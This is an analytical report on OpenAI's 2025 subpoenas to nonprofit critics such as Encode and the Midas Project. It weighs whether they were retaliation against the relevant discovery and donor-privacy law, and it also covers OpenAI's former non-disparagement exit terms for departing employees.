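The Midas Project and Johnston each received a 15-page subpoena, and Johnston described the two as identical. According to thezvi, most of the text resembles the subpoena Encode received, including the questions about Musk and Meta and the requests for all funding sources and everything about OpenAI's governance. It doesn't mention SB 53, as Kwon pointed out, but it does request documents about any potential investment in OpenAI by a for-profit company.

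The governance request was a greater burden on the Midas Project than on Encode, which spent much of its time on legislation. The Midas Project's dossier and open letter were both about how OpenAI was governed. Johnston wrote that OpenAI was asking, "practically speaking", for the names of everyone his group had talked to about the restructuring, including reporters, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees. The request doesn't ask for a list of contacts, but OpenAI could have compiled one if he had turned over every message on the subject, so his reading seems fair.

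Others often omit his qualification when they retell the story. For example, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* that OpenAI demanded all of the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former employees, which would include messages unrelated to the restructuring.

LASST's subpoena reportedly included requests about two California bills: SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed in 2024, and AB 501, which might have barred OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit. The AB 501 request has some connection to Musk's lawsuit, which also concerned the conversion, but SB 1047 had nothing to do with it.

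Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, told Field that its subpoena contained a few specific questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, followed by a request for everything the foundation had on OpenAI's structure and governance. She called it a "fishing expedition" into the foundation's strategy. The foundation had met OpenAI's representatives some months earlier and told them it had no financial or other relationship with Musk. FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said only that the subpoenas to his organization were "quite broad", like those to Encode and others.

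Page wrote that every subpoena he knew of included the requests about all funders and about OpenAI's governance. OpenAI's lawyers therefore seem to have used a common template and added questions about legislation for Encode and LASST. It is less clear whether CANI's subpoena followed the same pattern. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the Standard that the company mainly wanted to know who funded these organizations and whether the funders held stakes in its competitors.

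### Delivery and objections

OpenAI sent one subpoena to Encode's corporate address and had another delivered to Calvin at home. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) dates this to early August. Calvin says a sheriff's deputy knocked on a Tuesday evening as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

According to Kwon, the deputy was doing a private job, although many readers took the visit as a sign that OpenAI had called in the police. He wrote that the company's outside law firm had used its usual vendor, and that deputies often work part-time as process servers, people paid to deliver legal papers. He also said the vendor had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time, so the visit should not have surprised him. Calvin's post doesn't mention a call, and the two men disagree about how much warning Calvin had.

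At 7:07 p.m. on August 19, while Johnston was traveling in California, his roommate in Oklahoma texted him that a man was knocking on the door with legal documents. The man worked for a local firm called Smoking Gun Investigations. Johnston eventually received both subpoenas by email. Nothing in his account suggests that the man threatened anyone, but Landymore, in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, describes OpenAI's representatives turning up at his door with threats. Landymore also places the visit in the fall instead of August.

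A nonprofit that thinks a subpoena goes too far can respond in two main ways. It can send the other side a written objection, which usually leaves that side to decide whether to seek a court order. Or it can file a motion to quash, which asks the court to cancel the subpoena and costs much more.

In a written objection, Encode told OpenAI that it would not turn over any documents, because Musk didn't fund it, and explained why it would not provide private communications. Kwon's account is compatible with this. He said Calvin's lawyers replied in some cases that the material didn't exist and in others refused to respond, and he called the exchanges between the lawyers civil and professional. Calvin says OpenAI never replied to the objection. By October 10 Kwon was writing that discovery had closed, "and that's that", although most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

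So Encode handed over nothing, and OpenAI did not pursue the matter. The Midas Project's Johnston found a lawyer, talked with other recipients, and learned that lawyers thought the requests unreasonable and that he didn't have to produce everything. Field reported in October that he had so far avoided providing "the full extent" of the documents, which leaves open whether he provided some. What the other five organizations gave OpenAI, if anything, is not public.

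FLI received its subpoena on October 2, eight days before Kwon wrote that discovery was over, which left it very little time to answer. Tegmark had received a personal subpoena in August, so OpenAI had shown interest in the institute well before October.

### What the subpoenas cost the recipients

Encode had three full-time employees in 2025, not including Revanur, who was still in college. It had free legal representation, which Calvin estimated had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. That rough estimate is the closest thing to a public figure for legal fees. Calvin called the episode the "most stressful period" of his professional life.

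Even a nonprofit with free lawyers has to search its own records to comply with a subpoena. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that requests this broad require extensive searches and detailed answers, and that fighting them in court would cost about as much as complying. He thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. Encode objected and heard nothing more, so it seems to have avoided most of this expense, but it could not have known in August that OpenAI would give up.

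The Midas Project was smaller still. Johnston was its only employee, and he said its tax filing showed less than $75,000 in income for the previous year. Legal fees as large as those Calvin mentioned could have consumed much of that. Johnston thought the filing should also have settled OpenAI's question about whether Musk was secretly funding the group, since Musk would have had to be a "very thrifty" backer.

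Johnston's trouble getting insurance is the most concrete lasting harm any recipient has described. After the subpoenas arrived, he tried to buy legal insurance for the Midas Project, and every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one said it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Johnston said the subpoena had made his group more or less uninsurable, which he described as another way to constrain its speech.

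Johnston applied for insurance only after OpenAI had served him, so it is uncertain whether insurers would otherwise have covered a one-person watchdog that makes a living from criticizing large companies. Landymore also reports that Johnston blamed the refusals on news coverage of the dispute, and both he and OpenAI had contributed to that coverage. Still, one insurer cited the dispute as its reason, and the Midas Project was involved in it only because OpenAI had brought it in.

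Full compliance with the subpoenas would also have given OpenAI other people's confidential information. *The OpenAI Files* drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees and others close to the company, and the messages about the open letter contained private information about its signatories. Encode had a similar worry about request 7. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and thezvi thought it likely that current and former OpenAI employees had talked to Encode about the bill. Encode gave OpenAI nothing, and no recipient has reported that a source was exposed. But a source who read about the subpoenas in October would have learned that a small nonprofit's promise of confidentiality depends partly on whether it can afford to resist.

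The subpoenas may have hurt the San Francisco Foundation mainly by drawing attention away from OpenAI's restructuring. The foundation wanted the attorney general to secure independent governance for OpenAI's charitable assets, and the two attorneys general were close to a decision when news of the subpoenas broke. Bell complained that the press was now writing about subpoenas when it should have been covering the restructuring.

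### What recipients and their allies have said since

In an interview with the media group More Perfect Union, apparently from early 2026, Johnston said it was "a bit scary" that such a valuable company had his address. He also described the demands more loosely than he had in October, saying OpenAI had asked about every former employee his group had spoken to and what it had said to them. Landymore reports that Johnston concluded the AI industry was "ready to play hardball".

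Leaders of Eyes on OpenAI told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in January 2026 that the subpoenas were unusual and unsettling. Some thought hints of a connection to Musk could damage their credibility even if OpenAI never found one. Robert Ross, who had served on the commission OpenAI set up to advise it on its charitable work, called the subpoenas "distressing" and blamed the hypercompetitive culture of the AI business.

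By then the nonprofits were dealing with OpenAI as a possible funder as well as a legal opponent. In December 2025 the OpenAI Foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to more than 200 nonprofits. The foundation, itself a nonprofit, had joined OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk under its earlier name, OpenAI, Inc. The grant recipients included PICO California, a network of faith and community groups that was due to receive $450,000 and belongs to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition. PICO's director said the grant placed no limits on advocacy beyond the usual ones for charities, and that PICO would stay in the coalition.

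## Whether the subpoenas were retaliation or normal litigation

OpenAI says the subpoenas were an ordinary part of defending itself against Elon Musk, and the recipients say the lawsuit was a pretext. Both can be partly right, because each subpoena made several requests, and a lawyer could have had good reasons for some but not others.

### OpenAI's defense

In August 2025, the trial judge let OpenAI's harassment counterclaims against Musk go forward, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). To pursue those claims, OpenAI had to find out who took part in the campaign it alleged.

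Musk's own files, the obvious place to look, contained little. OpenAI's lawyers said Musk's side had explained the lack of documents about the bid by saying that the people involved had mostly talked instead of writing, Reuters reported that month. Two of his closest associates were also slow to hand over their messages. When an opponent keeps few records, outsiders' records become more important.

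Encode had also taken Musk's side in court. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that Encode was one of the first outsiders to do so and that its "funding has not been fully disclosed". He found it suspicious that a safety group would side with Musk. It was reasonable to wonder why one would, since Musk owned a competing AI company.

Kwon made a similar argument about the other recipients. He wrote that after Musk sued, several organizations, some of them very new, ran campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the campaigns, which is a fair question to ask of anyone who lobbies, and whether anyone was coordinating them. Ann O'Leary, the company's lawyer, also wanted to know about funders with stakes in any competitor, and accused the groups of continuing to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave", according to The Decoder.

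Even the breadth of the requests has an innocent explanation. Kwon said that lawyers ask for everything and then negotiate. They can narrow a broad request later, but may not get a chance to expand a narrow one before discovery closes. The request for a complete list of funders also makes some sense, because a rich donor like Musk can give through an intermediary, and asking only about his known companies might miss such a donation.

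Kwon's defense is weakest on SB 53. He wrote in a post that OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only offered comments on harmonizing it with other standards. Nathan Calvin of Encode says that OpenAI proposed, in a letter to Governor Newsom, waiving all the bill's requirements for any company that does evaluation work with the federal government. Kwon mentioned in the same post that OpenAI tests its models with the federal government's AI standards center, so if Calvin describes the letter correctly, the exemption would have covered OpenAI.

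### The critics' answer

Calvin concedes more to OpenAI than many of his supporters do. In posts that thezvi reproduces, he wrote that if OpenAI had only asked Encode about its funders and any contact with Musk, "maybe you could argue it was in good faith". He objected to the demand for his private messages about a bill the legislature was still debating. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said he, too, would gladly have answered a question about Musk. He pointed out that the subpoenas arrived while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to allow the restructuring. He thought OpenAI might have wanted to map its opponents or to bury them in paperwork when they had the most influence, but he didn't claim to know which.

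Michael Page, a former litigator and former OpenAI employee, also disputes the part of OpenAI's case that Calvin doesn't contest. Filing an amicus brief doesn't make a group a party to the lawsuit. Encode's brief discussed whether blocking the restructuring would serve the public interest, and nonprofits routinely file such briefs. Page wrote that it is highly unusual to subpoena them for it. He also said that the brief included information about funding. That doesn't quite contradict Kwon, since a statement of who paid for a brief reveals much less than a list of the organization's donors. But the timing also weakens Kwon's argument, because the judge had refused to block the restructuring in March, so by August she had already decided the motion that Encode's brief addressed.

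Page accepts that the counterclaims entitled OpenAI to some information from outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment, provided the requests were well founded and narrow. He thinks they were neither. He wrote that OpenAI's only reason to suspect these groups was that they opposed the restructuring, and that all the ones he knew of had publicly criticized Musk. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, added that most people in AI safety were skeptical of the restructuring. If so, a safety group could be expected to oppose it without any involvement from Musk.

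Page answered O'Leary's wider question by saying that nobody has a general legal right to know who funds their critics. This seems correct. If one of Encode's donors owned shares in Anthropic, a reporter might want to know, but that fact would not help a jury decide whether Musk had harassed OpenAI.

James Grimmelmann, the Cornell law professor, told Field it was "really hard" to see how Musk's possible funding of the nonprofits was relevant to the lawsuit, especially when the supposed links were so speculative. He is probably too strict. If Musk had secretly paid groups to attack OpenAI, that would have been good evidence for the claim that he was running a campaign against it. Grimmelmann is more persuasive when he says that requests like these might be appropriate between companies the size of X and OpenAI but are "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits.

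The critics don't agree about motive. Page thought the subpoenas were either a fishing expedition or deliberate intimidation, and that either way they burdened critics. Timothy Lee, a journalist, said he had covered such cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving this way. But he also found it plausible that OpenAI had hired lawyers who use scorched-earth tactics all the time and had not supervised them closely. Lee didn't think this explanation made OpenAI look better, but if the lawyers would have treated anyone this way, they weren't punishing criticism. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI employee, called the phrase "scorched earth" extremely hyperbolic.

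### Joshua Achiam's objection

Joshua Achiam criticized OpenAI while working there as its head of mission alignment. In a public reply to Calvin's post, he said he might be risking his whole career and wrote that "this doesn't seem great". He argued that OpenAI must not do things that make it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He commended Calvin for speaking up but took no position on SB 53.

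Achiam thought Musk really was out to get OpenAI, and he said the company could fight him on matters already in public view. He didn't accuse anyone of acting out of spite. He traced the dangerous use of power to "many small choices that are all borderline but get no pushback", which is closer to Lee's theory that the lawyers were unsupervised than to Calvin's theory that the subpoenas were meant to intimidate. He didn't claim to know who had approved the requests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about them.

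Achiam's post strongly suggests that a senior employee who believed in the company found the subpoenas hard to defend, but it is poor evidence of why the company sent them.

### What discovery law allows

In a federal lawsuit, each side may seek evidence that is relevant to the case and proportional to its needs. Courts judge proportionality by the importance of the issues, the money at stake, the parties' resources, and whether the burden of a request outweighs its benefit, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Case Amplifies Legal Tension Between Discovery, Privacy* explains. Musk's suit put billions of dollars at stake, so OpenAI could justify extensive requests, but the evidence it sought still had to be relevant.

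People and organizations outside a lawsuit get extra protection from subpoenas because the dispute isn't theirs. Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to take reasonable steps to avoid imposing an undue burden or expense on the people they subpoena, and it lets courts penalize those who don't. The duty applies as soon as they issue the subpoena, so planning to negotiate later doesn't fully excuse issuing a reckless one.

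OpenAI's partner Microsoft has benefited from a related protection. Authors who were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted confidential business documents from Microsoft, which wasn't a party to their case. Magistrate Judge Robert Illman's *order re Microsoft discovery* (2025) required them to show substantial need, even though the documents most likely concerned Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI. The standard covers commercial secrets, not advocacy, but the order shows that a court may require more when a nonparty holds the documents.

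These protections work only if someone invokes them, and if the recipient objects, the lawyers can drop the subpoena. Asking for too much therefore carries little risk. An aggressive lawyer with no grudge has good reason to do it, and so does a company that wants to frighten somebody.

### The privilege against revealing supporters

Nonprofits have a further defense under the First Amendment. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), Alabama demanded the names of the civil rights group's members in the state. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the demand because members who had been identified in the past had lost jobs and faced threats, and giving the state the list would lead other members to leave or discourage people from joining.

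*Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010) applied this reasoning to discovery in a lawsuit between private people. Two same-sex couples were challenging Proposition 8, California's ban on same-sex marriage, and asked the campaign behind it for its internal messages. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the court that heard Musk's case, held that the campaign first had to show that disclosure would probably discourage people from taking part. The couples then had to show that the messages were highly relevant, that their request was carefully drawn, and that they couldn't get the information elsewhere. The protection covered private messages about strategy among the campaign's core members.

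In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's rule that charities must give the attorney general the names of their largest donors. The state had a legitimate interest in catching fraud, but it was collecting far more names than it needed. The Court required the demand to fit its purpose closely, even though the state meant to keep the names confidential.

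If Encode had challenged its subpoena in court, a judge following these cases would probably have enforced some requests and rejected others. Any messages between Encode and Musk about attacking OpenAI would have been highly relevant to the counterclaims, and Encode might well have had to produce them. OpenAI would have had a much harder time getting a list of every donor, since it could have limited its request to Musk's money. Encode's internal strategy on SB 53 is close to what *Perry* protects and has little to do with anything the jury would decide. Calvin's messages to legislators may fall outside *Perry*, because legislators weren't part of Encode's core group, but OpenAI would still have had to explain why the messages were relevant.

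The Supreme Court ruled on donor privacy again on April 29, 2026, in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*. New Jersey's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, had subpoenaed donor information from a network of anti-abortion pregnancy centers. Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026) reports that the Court unanimously held that the centers could challenge the subpoena in federal court without waiting for a state court to enforce it. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues explain in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) that merely issuing the subpoena had injured the centers, because it would deter donors.

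*First Choice* has limited bearing on OpenAI's critics because it decided only who may sue and when, and it concerned a government's demand. *New Jersey AG Violated Pregnancy Center's Free Association by Demanding Donor Info* (O'Neil, 2026) quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch describing the earlier cases as "one official demand after another like the Attorney General's". A private company's subpoena carries a court's authority, so a nonprofit could argue that the same reasoning applies, but the Court didn't say so. The ruling also came about eight months after the first subpoenas, so OpenAI's lawyers could not have known of it when they sent them.

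The Court's reasoning does suggest that a subpoena can do harm even if nobody enforces it, because a donor who hears about the demand may stop giving long before any judge rules on it. OpenAI's subpoena could therefore have done harm even though OpenAI never made Encode produce any documents.

None of this settles whether the subpoenas were retaliation, because lawyers can violate the privilege through carelessness and a company can use a lawful subpoena to retaliate.

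### The August 2025 order

Calvin wrote that a magistrate judge, who handles disputes over evidence for the trial judge, had "chastised" OpenAI for its conduct in discovery. He seems to mean an order from late August 2025, which was narrower than many readers would assume.

OpenAI sought Meta's documents about any bid for OpenAI. On August 26, Musk's lawyers asked the court to deny the request. They said OpenAI already had bid documents from Musk and xAI, and that its "expansive discovery" had nothing to do with the current phase of the case. OpenAI replied that its requests were targeted and would "span weeks, not years". The magistrate judge sided with Musk and postponed the discovery, as Koenig reported.

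The same judge had earlier allowed OpenAI to look into the bid. In the passage Field quotes, the court was reconsidering after seeing how much discovery OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". Neither account names the judge, but it was probably Thomas Hixson. MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025) identifies him as the magistrate judge who ruled on another discovery dispute in the case that July.

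Neither account mentions a ruling on the nonprofits' subpoenas, and Encode's written objection had not put the question before a judge. thezvi tells Kwon that the judge had admonished OpenAI for going too far in looking for links between Encode and OpenAI's competitors, but the order is not known to have done that.

The order may even help OpenAI a little, because the judge was losing patience with the scope of requests that mainly concerned Musk, Meta and Zuckerberg, none of whom is a small critic. If OpenAI's lawyers overreached in those requests too, their overreach with Encode is weaker evidence of a grudge.

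### How OpenAI treated other people

All seven known recipients had criticized OpenAI, but this is weaker evidence of retaliation than Page suggests. If Musk had secret allies among nonprofits, they would have been attacking OpenAI, so an honest search for them would also have led to critics. A better test is whether OpenAI also subpoenaed outsiders who might have had evidence about Musk but hadn't campaigned against the restructuring.

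According to Fortune (2025), Meta objected that OpenAI's request was "overly burdensome" and that OpenAI should ask the people who had joined the bid. OpenAI then asked the judge to order Meta to comply. MLex reported that OpenAI also complained to the judge about Musk's associates Jared Birchall and Shivon Zilis. OpenAI therefore pursued these three harder for information about Musk than it pursued Encode, but they were also far more likely to have it.

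But the request to Meta, as Reuters describes it, was about bids for OpenAI. The subpoena to Encode went well beyond bids and covered a state bill, all of Encode's funders and OpenAI's governance. Some of the difference may come from the stage of the dispute, since lawyers often narrow a request before they ask a judge to enforce it. The difference is still the clearest sign that OpenAI asked its critics for things it didn't ask of others.

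OpenAI has also made aggressive demands in other lawsuits. In February 2025 Illman refused to let it see evidence from the authors' separate suit against Meta. He called the request a "broad swath of information" out of proportion to OpenAI's needs, according to Law360's *Judge Denies OpenAI's Bid For Discovery In Meta's IP Fight* (2025). In the New York Times' copyright suit, OpenAI sought the notes of the newspaper's reporters. Magistrate Judge Wang rejected a discovery motion by OpenAI and Microsoft in that case for lack of relevance, according to SDNY Blog. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, its lawyers asked for a list of the people who had attended his memorial.

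That last request looks like lawyers asking for anything that might conceivably help, whoever is on the other side, and is hard to explain as an attempt to silence policy critics. Gizmodo's *Judge Accuses Elon Musk and Sam Altman of 'Gamesmanship' in Court* reported that in July 2025 the judge in Musk's case similarly said both sides had "repeatedly over-litigated the case".

These cases make Lee's theory more credible, but they are imperfect comparisons. The Times and the Raines had sued OpenAI, and anyone who sues has to expect intrusive questions. They had also accused it of serious wrongdoing, so they can't show how OpenAI treats people who never criticized it. The cases do show that OpenAI's lawyers overreach against opponents, but they don't explain why the lawyers treated the nonprofits like opponents in court, when most of them opposed OpenAI only in a political argument.

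In 2021, the facial recognition company Clearview AI, while defending privacy lawsuits, subpoenaed researchers and nonprofits that had helped expose its work with the police. It asked for their communications with journalists, and withdrew the subpoenas after the press reported on them. At least one other AI company had therefore acted much as OpenAI did, although Lee had never heard of one. Clearview's example doesn't show that the practice is ordinary, because its targets were also its critics.

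### Applying the six signs

The timing of the subpoenas does little to support either side, because lawyers following the court's schedule would have sent them in the same months as lawyers trying to disrupt a campaign. Encode received its subpoena in early August, during the debate over SB 53 and the attorneys general's review of the restructuring. The judge let the counterclaims proceed at about the same time, and discovery had closed by October 10.

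OpenAI's stated reason fits some of its requests much better than others. It fits the questions about Musk well, and even thezvi, a harsh critic of the subpoenas, found the one about Musk's donations relatively well scoped. The governance request is harder to judge. Musk's suit was about OpenAI's structure, so the subject was relevant, and former employees who had talked to the nonprofits might have become witnesses for him. But OpenAI already had its own governance records, and a watchdog's drafts from 2025 could hardly show what Sam Altman had promised Musk a decade earlier.

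The requests about legislation are the hardest to explain as normal litigation. Musk had publicly supported SB 1047 in 2024, so a suspicious lawyer might have asked whether he was also behind SB 53. Request 7 covers that question, but only as one part of a demand for everything Encode had on the bill.

The comparisons support OpenAI on the questions about Musk but count against it on the others. OpenAI's leniency toward other critics doesn't show much about whether the subpoenas were retaliation. The Tech Oversight Project, for example, hadn't reported receiving one. A company trying to punish all its opponents would probably have subpoenaed that group, but a company trying to make an example of a few wouldn't have needed to.

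The questions in the subpoenas look like a much clearer **departure from normal practice** than the visits to people's homes. Page and Lee both think it strange to question the author of an amicus brief about its funding and lobbying. Page had worked with several of the recipients, so he isn't neutral, but Lee had no obvious stake. Home visits also occurred on Musk's side of the same lawsuit. His process servers and investigators tried 11 times to serve a former interim chief executive of OpenAI in person before a judge let Musk use Federal Express, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*.

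One of the critics' better arguments rests on Kwon's statement that OpenAI had long been asking "who is funding their efforts connected to both this lawsuit and SB53". Kwon was a senior executive defending the subpoena in public, and he named Encode's lobbying as one of the things the company wanted to know about. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that request 7 was a stray line from an outside lawyer. He did not say, however, that OpenAI wanted to punish Encode for the bill. thezvi and others blame Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs and has a reputation for hard political tactics, but they cite no evidence that he was involved in drafting the subpoena.

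**OpenAI's conduct after Encode objected** is mixed evidence of retaliation. According to Calvin, OpenAI never replied to the objection, and nobody has reported that it offered a shorter list. That fits poorly with Kwon's claim that lawyers start broad and then negotiate. But OpenAI didn't go to court to get the documents, as a company determined to wear Encode down might have done, though by then the August order had made success less likely. Kwon then defended the subpoenas as routine. It would have reassured thezvi much more if Kwon had blamed overzealous lawyers.

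The questions about legislation are hard to reconcile with the theory that the lawyers acted without supervision. A common template can explain the questions about governance and funders, but the subpoenas to Encode and LASST named different bills, and The Midas Project's didn't mention SB 53. Somebody seems to have considered what each group had lobbied for. A lawyer looking for Musk's influence might do that too, but would then have asked only about Musk's influence.

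| Requests | Grade | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, his associates and the bid for OpenAI | No sign | OpenAI put similar questions to people who weren't campaigning against it, and pursued them harder |
| A complete list of funders | Ambiguous | Musk could have given money indirectly, but O'Leary's stated interest went well beyond Musk |
| OpenAI's governance, and AB 501, the bill that might have barred the conversion | Ambiguous | The subject overlaps with Musk's lawsuit, but the requests reach far into the groups' own advocacy |
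| SB 53 and SB 1047 | Probable | The lawsuit doesn't explain a demand for everything about a safety bill, and the requests seem to follow each group's lobbying |

OpenAI had thin grounds for suspecting that Musk was involved with these groups, and almost none for the San Francisco Foundation, which had already told OpenAI that it had no ties to him. But a poorly supported suspicion of Musk's involvement is still a different motive from resentment of criticism.

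The requests about safety bills do not qualify as "documented" because no court has ruled on them and nobody outside OpenAI and its law firm knows who wrote them or why. OpenAI's instructions to the firm would probably show whether the requests were retaliation. Its next steps against Musk may also provide evidence. After the jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026, OpenAI's lawyer said the company was preparing to bring its counterclaims, according to *Jury Rules Against Elon Musk, Says His OpenAI Lawsuit Was Too Late* (2026). If OpenAI sincerely believed Musk was behind the nonprofits, it now has a reason to send them new requests about Musk alone.

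### The nonprofits that sued in November 2026

Some of the companies' critics have since sued them. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) noted the next day that no defendant had yet filed a response.

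If the case survives, the companies will almost certainly demand documents from the four groups, and the demand alone won't be a sign of retaliation. The groups chose to sue, so the defendants are entitled to test their claims. Even questions about money may be legitimate. The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, and the companies can't check that without looking at the groups' finances.

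But a plaintiff keeps some of its privacy. The Ninth Circuit protected the Proposition 8 campaign's internal messages even though the campaign was a party to the case. A demand for the name of every donor to Public Citizen would need a better reason than that Public Citizen sued. Subpoenas to groups that only support the lawsuit would need even closer scrutiny, because those groups would be in much the same position as Encode was in 2025. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Matthew Platkin, issued the donor subpoena in *First Choice* when he was New Jersey's attorney general, so he should know the arguments on both sides.

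## Non-disparagement clauses for departing employees

For about five years, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose their vested equity unless they promised never to disparage the company. These terms affected people who might otherwise have become critics, whereas OpenAI's subpoenas went to people who had already criticized it. The company dropped the terms in May 2024, within a week of the first press report about them.

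### How OpenAI's exit terms worked

OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements predate its threats to take away departing employees' equity. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post that tried to work out which former employees were still bound, traces the agreements back to at least 2017, when OpenAI was purely a nonprofit and had no equity to withhold. After it created its for-profit arm in 2019, it paid staff partly in units, which resemble shares and give the holder a claim on profits. It could then threaten to take these units away.

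When they joined, employees agreed to paperwork that required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or forfeit their units, including vested ones. A general release is usually a promise not to sue over past events, so few people would have read this requirement as a promise to stay silent.

Departing OpenAI employees saw the rest of the terms only when they left. The release was a long contract that, among other things, barred them for life from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI. The published wording has no exception for true statements. According to Vox, which obtained hundreds of pages of company documents, OpenAI offered in return only the equity employees had already earned.

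The contract also required employees to keep its terms confidential "now and forever", and even admitting that it existed was a breach. People who had signed therefore couldn't warn colleagues who were about to leave, and outsiders could mistake their silence for contentment.

OpenAI also gave departing employees little time to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, although the company's own rules allowed 60. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Fallout* (2024) that OpenAI extended the deadline for people who insisted. He also talked to a lawyer who drafts such contracts. The lawyer set out to defend OpenAI's terms as mostly standard practice, but called seven days highly unusual and thought 21 more typical.

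OpenAI threatened employees who kept refusing to sign with exclusion from the share sales it arranges, which are usually the only chance to sell. After one man declined to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped talking about cancelling his units and told him he could not take part in these sales without signing. The incorporation papers of the company that held the equity gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could sell and allowed it to reduce to zero the vested holding of anyone it dismissed.

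Former employees who signed the non-disparagement agreement were still at risk after selling all their OpenAI equity, because anyone who broke the agreement was liable without limit for the damage OpenAI suffered.

A court probably would not have enforced much of this. *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* argued that under contract law, one side generally can't impose new terms on the other without giving something in return, though its author had not seen the contracts or researched California law. Beth Barnes, METR's head of research, who had signed the release when she left OpenAI, wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that lawyers had since told her it was unlikely to be enforceable. But an employee with seven days to decide and no lawyer could hardly rely on the terms being unenforceable.

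### What it cost to refuse

Suppose an engineer called Leila leaves OpenAI in early 2024 with $100,000 in savings and 6,000 vested units, which are worth $1.5 million at the last share sale's price of $250 each. She wants to publish an article arguing that the company rushes its safety tests.

If she signs, she keeps the $1.5 million and can never publish the article. If she refuses, OpenAI might do nothing, since cancelling the units would invite a lawsuit and bad publicity. Suppose she sees a 10 percent chance that OpenAI cancels the units, and a 30 percent chance that it instead bars her from share sales for so long that the units are worth half as much to her. Her expected loss from refusing is then 10 percent of $1.5 million plus 30 percent of $750,000, or $375,000. That is more than three times her savings, even though she thinks OpenAI will probably do nothing.

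If Leila instead had no equity at stake and the company offered her $40,000 in severance pay for the same promise, refusing would mean giving up the $40,000, but it would leave her no worse off than before the offer.

Refusing also cost more the larger an employee's holding was. Long-serving employees would usually have had the most to lose, and they were likely to know the most about how the company worked. Leila couldn't improve her guesses by asking former colleagues who had signed, because they were not allowed to discuss the contract.

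### Kokotajlo's refusal and the two Vox reports

Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than people). He refused to sign the release, and believed he was giving up what would probably have become a huge sum. Because he had not promised secrecy, he could say so publicly.

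That same spring, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him, resigned within days of each other. Leike's first public statement was just "I resigned." People wondered why former employees said so little. On May 17, Kelsey Piper (2024) gave a reason in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. She had seen the exit contract and described its lifelong ban on disparagement, its secrecy and its threat to equity.

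OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources told her this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Mowshowitz wrote that everybody had signed until Kokotajlo refused, which is probably too strong. Several other former employees have said they were never bound, and some of them may have turned the contract down. But Kokotajlo's refusal was the one that became public.

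On May 18 Altman apologized, writing that the provision should never have been in any document and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Piper's second report for Vox, a few days later, cast doubt on his claim that he did not know. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, which gave the company powers over vested equity, on April 10, 2023. Jason Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret contract.

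Altman's denial could be true, since a signature doesn't prove that he read every clause of a long corporate document, but it is much harder to believe that nobody in the leadership knew. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI claimed to have noticed the problem in February, and he found it highly implausible that management had not known earlier. Lightcap signed papers with the old terms as late as April 29, so on either account OpenAI kept using them after noticing the problem.

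### The release of May 2024

Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the contracts at a staff meeting on May 22, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed their exit papers. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

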